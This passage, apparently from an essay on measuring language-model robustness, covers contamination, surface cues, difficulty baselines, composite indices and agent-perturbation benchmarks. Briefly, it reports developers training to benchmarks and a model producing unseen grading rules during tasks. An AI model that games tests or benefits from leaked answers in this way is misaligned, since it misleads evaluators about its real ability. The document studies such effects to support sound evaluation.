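Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the tenth of questions that had the largest measured losses, because many of those losses were large by chance. In a separate analysis, they chose the questions using half of the answers and measured the loss using the other half. For GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test, the measured loss fell from 16.9 points to 5.3.

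The way test items are selected can distort a measured drop, even when no language model selects them. The makers of ImageNet-V2, a close copy of the ImageNet test, tried to match the original images by how often human annotators had accepted their labels. Those acceptance rates were noisy, so some images were chosen because their measured rates happened to be too high, and these images were harder than they appeared. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) estimates that correcting for this reduces the drop in image classifiers' accuracy from 11.7 percentage points to 3.6.

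## Finding what caused a drop

A drop that is too large to be noise can still have several causes. Suppose a model solves the problem about Mia's pens but fails this variant:

> A pen costs 2.85 dollars. Omar buys 37 pens and pays 200 dollars. How much change does he get?

The answer is 94.55 dollars. An index gives the same number for three different causes of a wrong answer. The model may have memorized the answer to the original problem. It may have learned to subtract whenever a problem mentions a banknote, and this one doesn't mention one. Or the multiplication may be harder, in which case people would make more mistakes too.

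| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the original problems | Write fresh problems of the same difficulty | The model does worse on them, but people don't |
| The model depends on a surface feature | Write fresh problems with and without the feature | The model does worse mainly when the feature is missing |
| The new problems are harder | Give the same variants to people and other models | They lose about as much |

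### Memorized problems

Suppose a model's true skill is 70% on both the seed problems and the variants, but its training data included half of the seed problems with their answers. It recites those answers and solves 70% of the other half, so its clean score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. On the variants it scores 70%. The 15-point drop comes entirely from the memorized answers, though it looks like an effect of the shift.

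If a model has memorized a share *m* of the seed problems and its true accuracy is *s*, then

false drop = *m* × (1 − *s*)

For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the same leak creates a false drop of only 2.5 points, because the model would have solved nearly all the leaked problems anyway. A small drop in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

If evaluators know which problems leaked, they can leave out those problems and their variants. Both scores in the example are then 70%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which keeps the leaked problems and marks them all wrong. This is a sensible lower limit for a leaderboard, but not a clean score. In the example it would be 35%, so the false drop of 15 points would become a false gain of 35 points.

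One way to find leaked problems is to show a model only part of each one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the first part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and checks whether the model's continuation matches the original text or contains the right answer. Given "A pen costs 3 dollars. Mia buys 4 pens and pays with a", a model might continue with "20-dollar note" by luck. If it completes hundreds of problems word for word, luck is not a plausible explanation.

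*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter test, in which the model sees no part of the problem it might recite. The researchers gave models some solved examples and one benchmark question, let them keep writing after the answer, and searched the output for other problems from the same benchmark. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a 2026 model from Baidu, wrote out 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions. One of the reproduced problems included the original's misspelling "examble". The model also reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

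A model may have trained on test questions even if it doesn't recite any of them. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) found that measures of memorization were nearly perfect at identifying heavily leaked examples but poor when contamination was low. Yet even low contamination can affect results. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) detected the effect of a single copy of the MATH test set in a model's training data. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in the training data of research models and found that one copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

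### Fresh problems of the same difficulty

Testing models on new problems removes the need to find every leaked problem, but the new ones must be as easy as the originals. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. They discarded problems on which a second solver got a different answer, then chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

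Human annotators also tested whether the new problems resembled those in GSM8K. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was apparently no harder.

The largest drop on the new problems among the tested models, all from 2024 or earlier, was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did consistently worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

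Leaks explained only part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version scored best on GSM8K. Either would raise the clean score without a leak.

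*MathRobust-LV* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and found that all of them did worse on GSM1k.

Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, applied the idea to the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They wrote variants of 100 problems and tested models that are now dated. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 51% on the originals to 43% on the variants, GPT-4o from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 28% to 27%. The abstract reports a 19.6-point drop for o1-preview, which doesn't match the paper's table of paired scores.

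Gulati and colleagues attribute the drops to memorization. In 63 of the variants, they changed only the wording and the variable names, so the mathematics is no harder. But a model that depends on familiar wording or notation would also lose accuracy on those 63, so a drop there isn't enough to show that the model memorized the problems. The other 37 variants also have new constants, and are only assumed to be as hard as the originals.

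The paper also includes a deliberate leak, in which further training raised one model's score on the original problems from 23% to 80% and its score on the variants from 12% to 33%. A leak alone can therefore create a very large gap, even though some of its benefit carries over to the variants. *LogitTrace* (2025) cites similar evidence of this carryover for rephrased and translated problems. A leak can also lower scores on variants. *Hubble* reports that on WinoGrande, a test of choosing the word that fits a sentence, models did worse on slightly altered versions of leaked items than on unseen items. The formula for the false drop is only an approximation because it ignores both the carryover and the harm.

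The most direct check compares a contaminated copy of a model with a clean one, though few evaluators can train both copies of a leading model. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) made this comparison for models that answer questions about images. On altered versions of the test, contaminated models' scores fell by up to 46%, while clean models' scores stayed fairly stable.

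An easier check is to compare the drop on variants of a benchmark's training problems with the drop on variants of its test problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues found that the small drops on simple variants came mainly from variants of problems in MATH's public training set. Most models' scores barely changed on variants of the test problems. This fits memorization, because developers freely train on the training problems but are supposed to avoid the test problems.

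### Surface features

A model can rely on a feature of the wording even when it has never seen the problem. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used new test items to separate this cause from memorisation. The items use the same task as MNLI, judging how one sentence relates to another. In MNLI, words like "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction, so a model can sometimes answer without reading the first sentence.

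The researchers based their items on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026, which none of the tested models could have seen. They used 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 that avoided its best-known cues, then deleted words from both. The table shows the share of above-chance performance that remained, as a range across models.

| Words deleted | MNLI-style items | Items without cues |
|---|---|---|
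| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Performance fell less on the MNLI-style items than on the other group when the nouns were deleted, which leaves "not" in place. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not". Memorization can't explain this reversal on new items. The two groups differed in other ways, such as sentence length, but length alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

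Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also looked for an effect of exposure on the older benchmarks. They compared items whose first sentence appeared in a large public training collection with items whose first sentence did not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and those differences were not all in the same direction.

Surface cues can make a model look robust as well as fragile. When the nouns are removed from MNLI items, people find many of the items difficult or impossible to judge, yet the models kept much of their performance. A small drop on such a test is therefore no reason to trust a model on problems without the cues.

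The same design would work for word problems. If a model seems to add whenever a problem contains the phrase "in all", evaluators can write new problems containing the phrase, some that call for addition and some that don't. A model that depends on the phrase would fail mainly on the problems that don't call for addition, whereas one that had only memorized the benchmark would do about equally well on both groups.

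Comparing different edits can also narrow down the cause. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tests word problems in several languages, found that new names lowered scores little and new numbers lowered them much more. That makes dependence on particular names unlikely, but the drop from new numbers could come from memorized answers or from harder arithmetic. *SMART* (2025), which scores reasoning and arithmetic separately, found that irrelevant text did the most damage to reasoning, while new numbers and extra operations did the most damage to arithmetic.

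Another way to check whether harder arithmetic caused a drop is to let the model write a program, since a computer multiplies large numbers as reliably as small ones. Kutakh (2026) tried this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. The model lost 1.3 points when it reasoned in words and 1.7 when it wrote a program, so harder arithmetic probably didn't cause that small drop.

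### Harder problems

Some problems are harder for every solver, including one trained on that kind of problem. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate this extra difficulty from a failure to adapt. They use two baselines:

- The source drop is the model's score on its own kind of data minus its score on the new kind. It is the ordinary drop.
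- The target drop is the score of a model trained on the new kind of data minus the score of the model that moved there, both measured on the new data.

The source drop minus the target drop is the extra difficulty of the new data. Their example has three kinds of data, A, B and C:

| Shift | Trained and tested on old kind | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained and tested on new kind | Source drop | Target drop |
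|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The first two source drops are equal, but the model trained on A does better on C than one trained on C, so the whole drop on C comes from its difficulty. From C to A, the score rises by 15 points despite a loss of 5, because A is so much easier.

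Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models, from small classifiers to GPT-4, all now dated. The larger language models received a few worked examples in the prompt, from either the old or the new kind of data, instead of being retrained. When GPT-4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, its largest source drop was 11 points and its largest target drop was 2.

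Across most tasks, the difference in difficulty predicted the source drop well and the target drop poorly. This is partly by definition, because the source drop equals the target drop plus that difference. Still, the result shows that a large source drop often reflects a move to harder material. When researchers report only the source drop, deliberately hard tests are especially likely to make models look more fragile than they are.

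Someone who can't train a model on the new problems can use people as the baseline. If a model falls from 90% to 76% on a set of variants and people fall from 90% to 80%, a typical solver would lose about 10 of the 14 points the model lost. When the starting scores differ, the drops can't be compared directly.

Other models are cheaper to test than people, but as with effective robustness, a leak that affects all of them can go unnoticed. A human baseline avoids that problem, but a task's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for a model. For example, long multiplication is hard for a person without a calculator and trivial for a model that can run code. It is best to use both baselines when the budget allows.

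### Longer problems

Difficulty and fragility are hardest to separate when the new problems need more steps. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generated problems of increasing complexity from 40 templates, such as finding the rank of larger and larger matrices. It tested four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy started near 100% and fell toward zero as complexity rose, although the problems still fitted within the models' length limits.

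Sun and colleagues point out that longer solutions offer more chances to make a mistake, which is a reason not to call this fragility. A solver that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish 82% of 10-step problems, 45% of 40-step problems and 13% of 100-step problems. Its accuracy falls with length even though its skill at each step stays the same, as a careful person's would.

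The evidence for fragility is how steeply accuracy falls. In *OMEGA*, a summary of the same research, Dziri (2025) reports that two or three additional steps could take accuracy from 80% to near zero. A fall from 80% to 5% over three added steps would require a success rate of about 40% on each, far below the rate on the earlier steps. Dziri concludes that the models had learned patterns at particular levels of complexity without fully learning the underlying methods.

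A "step" can involve a lot of extra work, however. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand takes 36 single-digit products, and multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes 49. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on the first task should succeed about 74% of the time on the second if its error rate per product stays the same. Accuracy of 70% on the second task would then reflect ordinary difficulty, while accuracy near zero would be evidence of fragility.

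Evaluators should use the error rate on short problems and the number of operations in longer ones to predict the loss in accuracy, and treat only the loss beyond that prediction as fragility. They should also read some of the failed answers, because a count of operations would not predict some kinds of failure. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, for example, the right answer appeared early and the model later abandoned it.

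### Training to the index

Once an index is public, developers can train a model on the kinds of change it measures. This may improve the index without making the model more resistant to other changes. If users mostly make typos, training on typos helps them, but a better index after that training doesn't show that the model will also cope better with irrelevant sentences or new problem types.

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues trained small models from 2024 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and the gains varied widely by type of problem. According to Dziri, accuracy rose by an average of 38 points on familiar kinds of problem and by 19 on moderately harder versions. On problems that combined two separately trained skills, it typically rose by less than 6 points. After training on matrix rank, one model gained 56 points on familiar problems but lost 30 on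 problems that called for a different method, a loss that an index based only on familiar problems would have missed.

Evaluators can detect this by holding out a whole family of perturbations. In this invented example, a developer trains a model on typos and rewording, while the evaluators keep irrelevant sentences secret:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 80% | 80% |
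| Typos and rewording | 68% | 78% |
| Irrelevant sentences (held out) | 66% | 67% |

The drop shrinks from 12 points to 2 on the trained families but only from 14 to 13 on the held-out family, so almost none of the improvement carried over. Holding out a few typo problems would not have revealed this, because the model had learned to handle typos in general.

When no earlier version of the model is available, other models can serve as the baseline. If they lose about as much on irrelevant sentences as on typos, a model that loses 13 points on irrelevant sentences and 2 on typos was probably trained to handle typos.

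Recent coding models score lower when benchmark tasks are changed slightly, which is consistent with training to the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" when the developer optimizes for a test without using its actual problems. The paper compares 89 programming tasks with versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The scores could also have fallen because the changed tasks are harder, so it would help to know how much people's scores fall on the same changes.

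A different set of tasks also provides more direct evidence of a leak for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. While solving 9 of the 63 tasks, the model wrote apparent grading rules that were neither in its instructions nor in anything it had accessed during the task. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one task.

Held-out problems don't stay secret forever, because evaluators usually have to send them to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on GSM1k problems obtained this way, but they kept a few extra problems out of the test in case it happened.

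## Combining several kinds of shift into one score

A composite index combines a model's results on several kinds of shift, such as typos, irrelevant sentences and new numbers, into one score. Without it, someone comparing ten models on these three shifts would have to read thirty separate performance drops. The makers of the index have to choose which shifts to include, how to put the results on a common scale, how to weight them, and whether to report the average or the worst.

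In this invented example, two models have the same clean score:

| | Drop with typos | Drop with irrelevant sentences | Mean drop | Worst drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 2 points | 30 points | 16 points | 30 points |
| Model L | 16 points | 16 points | 16 points | 16 points |

The mean is the loss a user would see if half the problems had typos and the other half had irrelevant sentences. If 80% had typos, Model K would lose 7.6 points (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30). If only 20% had typos, it would lose 24.4 points. Model L would lose 16 points either way, so Model K is the better choice for anyone who expects more typos than irrelevant sentences.

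The worst drop suits a user who can't predict the mix of shifts. But it comes from a single test, which makes it noisier than the mean, and adding another kind of shift can never lower it. Worst drops are therefore comparable only between models evaluated on the same set of tests.

### Dividing by a reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to the ImageNet test photographs at five severities each. Some corruptions are harder than others: fog often hides an object more than extra brightness does. To adjust for this, they divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

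corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier, scored 76.7.

The mCE describes how often a model fails on corrupted pictures, not how much it loses. For the loss, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error first:

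relative corruption error = sum of (model's error − model's clean error) / sum of (AlexNet's error − AlexNet's clean error)

Both sums again run over the five severities. ResNet-50 averaged 105.0 over the 15 corruptions, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two generations of classifier.

That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Based on the published error rates, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. The drops are similar, at 35 and 37 points, but ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by relative drop, because it lost 49% of its correct answers while AlexNet lost 63%.

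### What the reference does to the weights

Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", but the choice of baseline also determines how much each corruption counts. AlexNet, their baseline, fails on 56.5% of brightened pictures and 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). One percentage point of error on brightened pictures therefore adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point on noisy ones.

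The relative version weights the corruptions even more unequally, because AlexNet loses only 13 points to brightness but 49 to impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small classifier, lost about 55 points to impulse noise and about 40 to JPEG compression, but its relative corruption errors were 114 for the noise and 229 for JPEG. The smaller loss gets twice the score because AlexNet loses few points to JPEG compression.

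These weights can reverse a ranking. The two classifiers below are invented, but the last column uses AlexNet's real error rates.

| | Error, brightness | Error, impulse noise | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 30% | 70% | 50% | 64.5 |
| Model N | 40% | 58% | 49% | 66.8 |

Model N is ahead on the plain average but falls behind Model M once their errors are divided by AlexNet's. AlexNet's errors are a poor reason to prefer either model, since they don't show how often users will encounter bright or noisy pictures. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sensibly reports the plain average beside the mCE. It also names the source of its AlexNet figures, because research groups had prepared the pictures in slightly different ways.

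The choice of shifts also affects the weights. ImageNet-C contains four kinds of blur and three kinds of noise, so blur counts for more. In an index built from three kinds of typo and one kind of irrelevant sentence, typos would have three quarters of the weight. Averaging within each family first, then across families, gives each family equal weight.

### HAL's robustness score

The reliability evaluation of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses each agent's own clean accuracy as the reference. Rabanser and colleagues calculate three retained fractions and average them:

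robustness = (fault + environment + prompt) / 3

The fault part of the score measures performance when software tools fail with a probability of 20%. The environment part measures it when details such as field names and date formats change, and the prompt part measures it across five paraphrases of each task. Each part is capped at 1 so that a gain under one shift can't hide a loss under another. Parts of 1.20 and 0.80, for example, average 0.90 with the cap but would average 1.00 without it.

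A loss can still disappear among parts that stay near 1. The tracker's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and files, lists three agents with the same robustness:

| Agent's clean accuracy | Fault | Environment | Prompt | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.5% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 52.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 31.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

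Paraphrasing reduces the third agent's successes by 26% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 18%. HAL's *Key Findings* page reports that most models score near the maximum on the other two parts and differ mainly in how they handle paraphrases. Averaging the three parts therefore shrinks the most informative difference between models to a third of its size.

Reporting the lowest part would avoid this, provided the report names the shift. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the lowest part is 0.872 in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for paraphrases, and 0.919 in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for changes to the environment. The evaluation used only 26 tasks, so differences of this size are weak evidence that one model is more robust.

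HAL also averages robustness with consistency (how similar repeated runs are) and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) to get overall reliability. On GAIA, two agents tie at 0.79:

| | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Another agent | 34.4% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

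The second agent keeps all its accuracy when conditions change, but its starting accuracy is little more than half of GPT-5.5's. Reliability also depends on the benchmark. HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. They argue that an average would obscure the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. The same reasoning supports a robustness average that excludes any kind of shift where failures are especially harmful.

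### BRUCE and parts with different units

The parts of HAL's robustness score are at least all retained fractions of accuracy. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, combine quantities that have no common unit. They blurred, cropped, rotated and lowered the contrast of pictures in science and mathematics questions, then tested seven models that read both images and text. Their Robustness Corruption Index (RCI), on which lower is better, is

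RCI = (accuracy part + calibration part + entropy part + failure part) / 4

- The accuracy part is the relative drop.
- The calibration part is the change, in either direction, in the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.
- The entropy part is the relative fall in the variety of the model's answers over the whole test. It reaches 1 if a model with varied answers starts choosing "B" every time.
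- The failure part gives a severity weight to each kind of mistake among answers that flipped from right to wrong.

As printed, the failure formula uses only the flipped answers, so one flip and a hundred flips of the same kind give the same value. The entropy part can also be negative, and then more varied answers offset a loss of accuracy.

A total of 0.2 is hard to interpret. The table gives accuracy and average RCI for four of the results, two on MathVista (visual mathematics questions) and two on MMJEE (chemistry questions).

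| Model and test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered pictures | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, MathVista | 32.41% | 32.41% | 0.203 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MathVista | 71.85% | 69.35% | 0.120 |
| GPT-4.1, MMJEE | 21.74% | 20.79% | 0.312 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, MMJEE | 0.00% | 0.82% | 0.298 |

LLaVA-NeXT lost no accuracy on average, yet its index is worse than that of InternVL2.5-8B, which lost 2.5 points. The difference must come from the other parts of the index, which the results table does not list. Claude Opus 4.7 got no answers right on the original problems, so its relative drop is undefined, but its index still makes it look slightly more robust than GPT-4.1.

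Rehman and Shafique weight the parts equally because they know of no theory that favors one over another. When they tried other weights, the new totals correlated with the originals at about 0.95 to 0.99, which suggests that the broad pattern doesn't depend on the weights. Models with similar totals could still swap places under different weights, and the total still has no unit.

Equal weights also don't give the parts equal influence. Suppose each part has a weight of 0.25. If the accuracy part varies from 0 to 0.5 between models and the calibration part from 0 to 0.05, accuracy can change the total by 0.125 and calibration by only 0.0125.

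Confidence scores aren't available for some models, so Rehman and Shafique leave out the calibration part of the index for those models and average the other three. This leaves a model's index unchanged only if the missing part would have equaled the average of the others, so it can help or harm a model, though they argue that it does neither. For example, a model whose other parts are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12 has an index of 0.20. If its calibration part would be 0.04, including it would lower the index to 0.16 with no change in the model's behavior. A fair comparison would use only the parts available for every model.

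A second index, T-RCI, covers pictures cropped progressively from one side. One of its five equally weighted parts is the share of the picture removed, which is the same for every model, so the index counts the severity of the crop as damage. In one example, the index rises to 0.15 while the model's answer is still correct, which Rehman and Shafique interpret as an early sign of failure. If that value belongs to the 60% crop, the largest at which they report a correct answer, then 0.12 of the 0.15 comes from the size of the crop (0.6 / 5).

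### When a total represents its parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, study when a benchmark's average fairly represents the groups of problems inside it. Their measure, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1:

1. Divide the benchmark into *k* groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues group problems on which a model makes similar predictions.
2. Multiply each group's share of the problems by e^(−(*d* / *b*)²), where *d* is the group's accuracy minus the overall accuracy and *b* is a measure of the typical spread between groups.
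3. Rescale the results to add up to 1, and call each one *p*.
4. Calculate −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) / ln *k*.

Suppose a model scores 80% on three groups of equal size and 40% on a fourth. The average is 70%, and the fourth group is so far below it that its *p* is almost zero, so HARMONY is about ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open-weight models. They then removed very similar problems, more of them from benchmarks with low HARMONY values. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The original average on PubMedQA had therefore depended heavily on how many problems of each kind the benchmark contained.

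The formula is poorly suited to an index with few kinds of shift. Suppose Models K and L both have clean scores of 90%. K scores 88% with typos and 60% with irrelevant sentences, while L scores 74% with each. Both of K's scores are 14 points from its average, so they get equal values of *p*, and HARMONY is a perfect 1 for both models. The same is true for any two groups of equal size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using the measure to complement results for each group.

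Their experiment suggests a simpler check, which is to leave out one kind of shift at a time. Without typos, Model K's mean drop rises from 16 to 30, and without irrelevant sentences it falls to 2. Model L's stays at 16 in both cases. When a mean changes as much as Model K's, the separate drops should be reported with it.

### What to publish beside a composite

A reader can undo a composite and rebuild it with other weights if its makers publish:

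- the clean score, and the score for each kind of shift and severity, with the number of problems
- the values of any parts that are not accuracy scores, such as calibration
- the reference model's exact version and its scores on the same tests
- the full formula, including weights, caps and the rule for missing parts.

Readers can recover ResNet-50's accuracy of about 39% from its corruption errors and the published AlexNet error rates. Similarly, in HAL's tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt part of 0.82 and clean accuracy of 52.5% imply that it solved about 43% of the paraphrased GAIA tasks. Readers can't recover the accuracy from a part of exactly 1.00 because of the cap, so the uncapped scores should be available too.

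Publishing the formula also lets outsiders find mistakes. Four readers independently noticed a flaw in an early version of HAL's outcome-consistency score, one component of reliability. It gave a task zero unless all of an agent's repeated runs had the same outcome. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected score as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task now scores 0.36 instead of 0.

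## Comparing models on accuracy and shift together

A model whose score falls the least when tasks change can still be among the worst to use. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a set of professional tasks called APEX-Agents, then on altered versions of the same tasks. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop, losing only 2.5% of its score on the original tasks, but that score was also the lowest of the ten, at 40.0 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 lost 12.8 points, compared with 1.0 for Kimi-K3, but still scored 29 points higher than Kimi-K3 on the altered tasks.

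The clean score can mislead just as badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest of the ten, 88.0, and scored 47.0 on the altered tasks.

### Plotting both scores

A graph that plots each model as a point, with its clean score on the horizontal axis and its shifted score on the vertical axis, shows both accuracy and the drop under shift. Models that lose nothing lie on the diagonal, and the drop is a point's vertical distance below it. The same graph is used to measure effective robustness, which is whether a model's loss is unusual for its accuracy. Someone choosing a model can look for points above and to the right of others. A model in that position has higher scores on both axes, so it will do better on average whatever share of the work is shifted, provided that the shift resembles the tested one.

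Plotting the drop on the vertical axis instead of the shifted score can mislead. No model has a smaller drop than Kimi-K3, so no model beats it on both axes of that graph, even though seven of the other nine have higher clean and shifted scores. On APEX-Agents, only GPT-5.6-Sol (85.5 clean, 80.6 shifted) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have no model above them on both scores. The rest can be set aside, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is practically tied with GPT-5.6-Sol, trailing it by 1.5 points on the clean score and 0.3 on the shifted score.

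### Ten models on two agent benchmarks

Xu and colleagues altered four of the sources of information an agent works from: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, notes from earlier conversation, and the description of the software tools. They altered each source in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error, which makes 12 kinds of perturbation.

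One task asks how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings, and the target costs 4.5 times earnings and earns 466 million dollars, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or 5,871.6 million. The perturbation deletes 17.1 from the carried-over notes, but the agent can still open a slide deck where the figure appears twice, or ask the user for it. In the run the paper describes, the agent did neither. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

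DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected the perturbations, which is not ideal because it was also one of the ten models tested. A separate language model checked that each altered task kept its goal and could still be solved.

Each model attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, once in their original form and once under each of the 12 perturbations, for 300 altered attempts per benchmark. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that span several software applications and are graded pass or fail. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are those, out of 79, whose runs all finished within the computing budget.

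| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Altered | Relative drop | Toolathlon, clean | Altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
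| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The models' relative drops on the two benchmarks are almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation is about 0.05), which a composite of the two would hide.

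For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, the most harmful perturbations also differed between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures and irrelevant additions did the most damage, and several combinations were about equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other perturbation.

The size of an edit predicted its effect poorly. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about 5. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents can notice or work around a fake or missing tool, whereas a false description raises no error because the agent can still call the tool. Each of these three types of edit has only 19 to 23 altered tasks.

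GPT-5.6-Sol's Toolathlon score of 34.0 needs care. Toolathlon tasks are pass or fail, so one attempt at each of 25 tasks can only give a multiple of 4. Leaving out a few unscored runs would not produce 34.0 either.

The other is DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 47.0. Xu and colleagues read every run in which this model failed an altered task after solving the original. They count 20 such failures on Toolathlon, which fits the scores, but only 10 on APEX-Agents. If APEX-Agents were graded pass or fail, a fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 attempts would require at least 123. Partial credit could explain the difference if a great many altered attempts were partly right, but Xu and colleagues don't reconcile the numbers, so this drop, the largest in the table, is also the one that most needs checking.

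### How much shifted work changes the choice

Taking the published scores as they are, a buyer choosing between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol for work like APEX-Agents has to weigh a slightly higher clean score against a much higher altered one. If a share *p* of the work resembles the altered tasks, a model's expected score is

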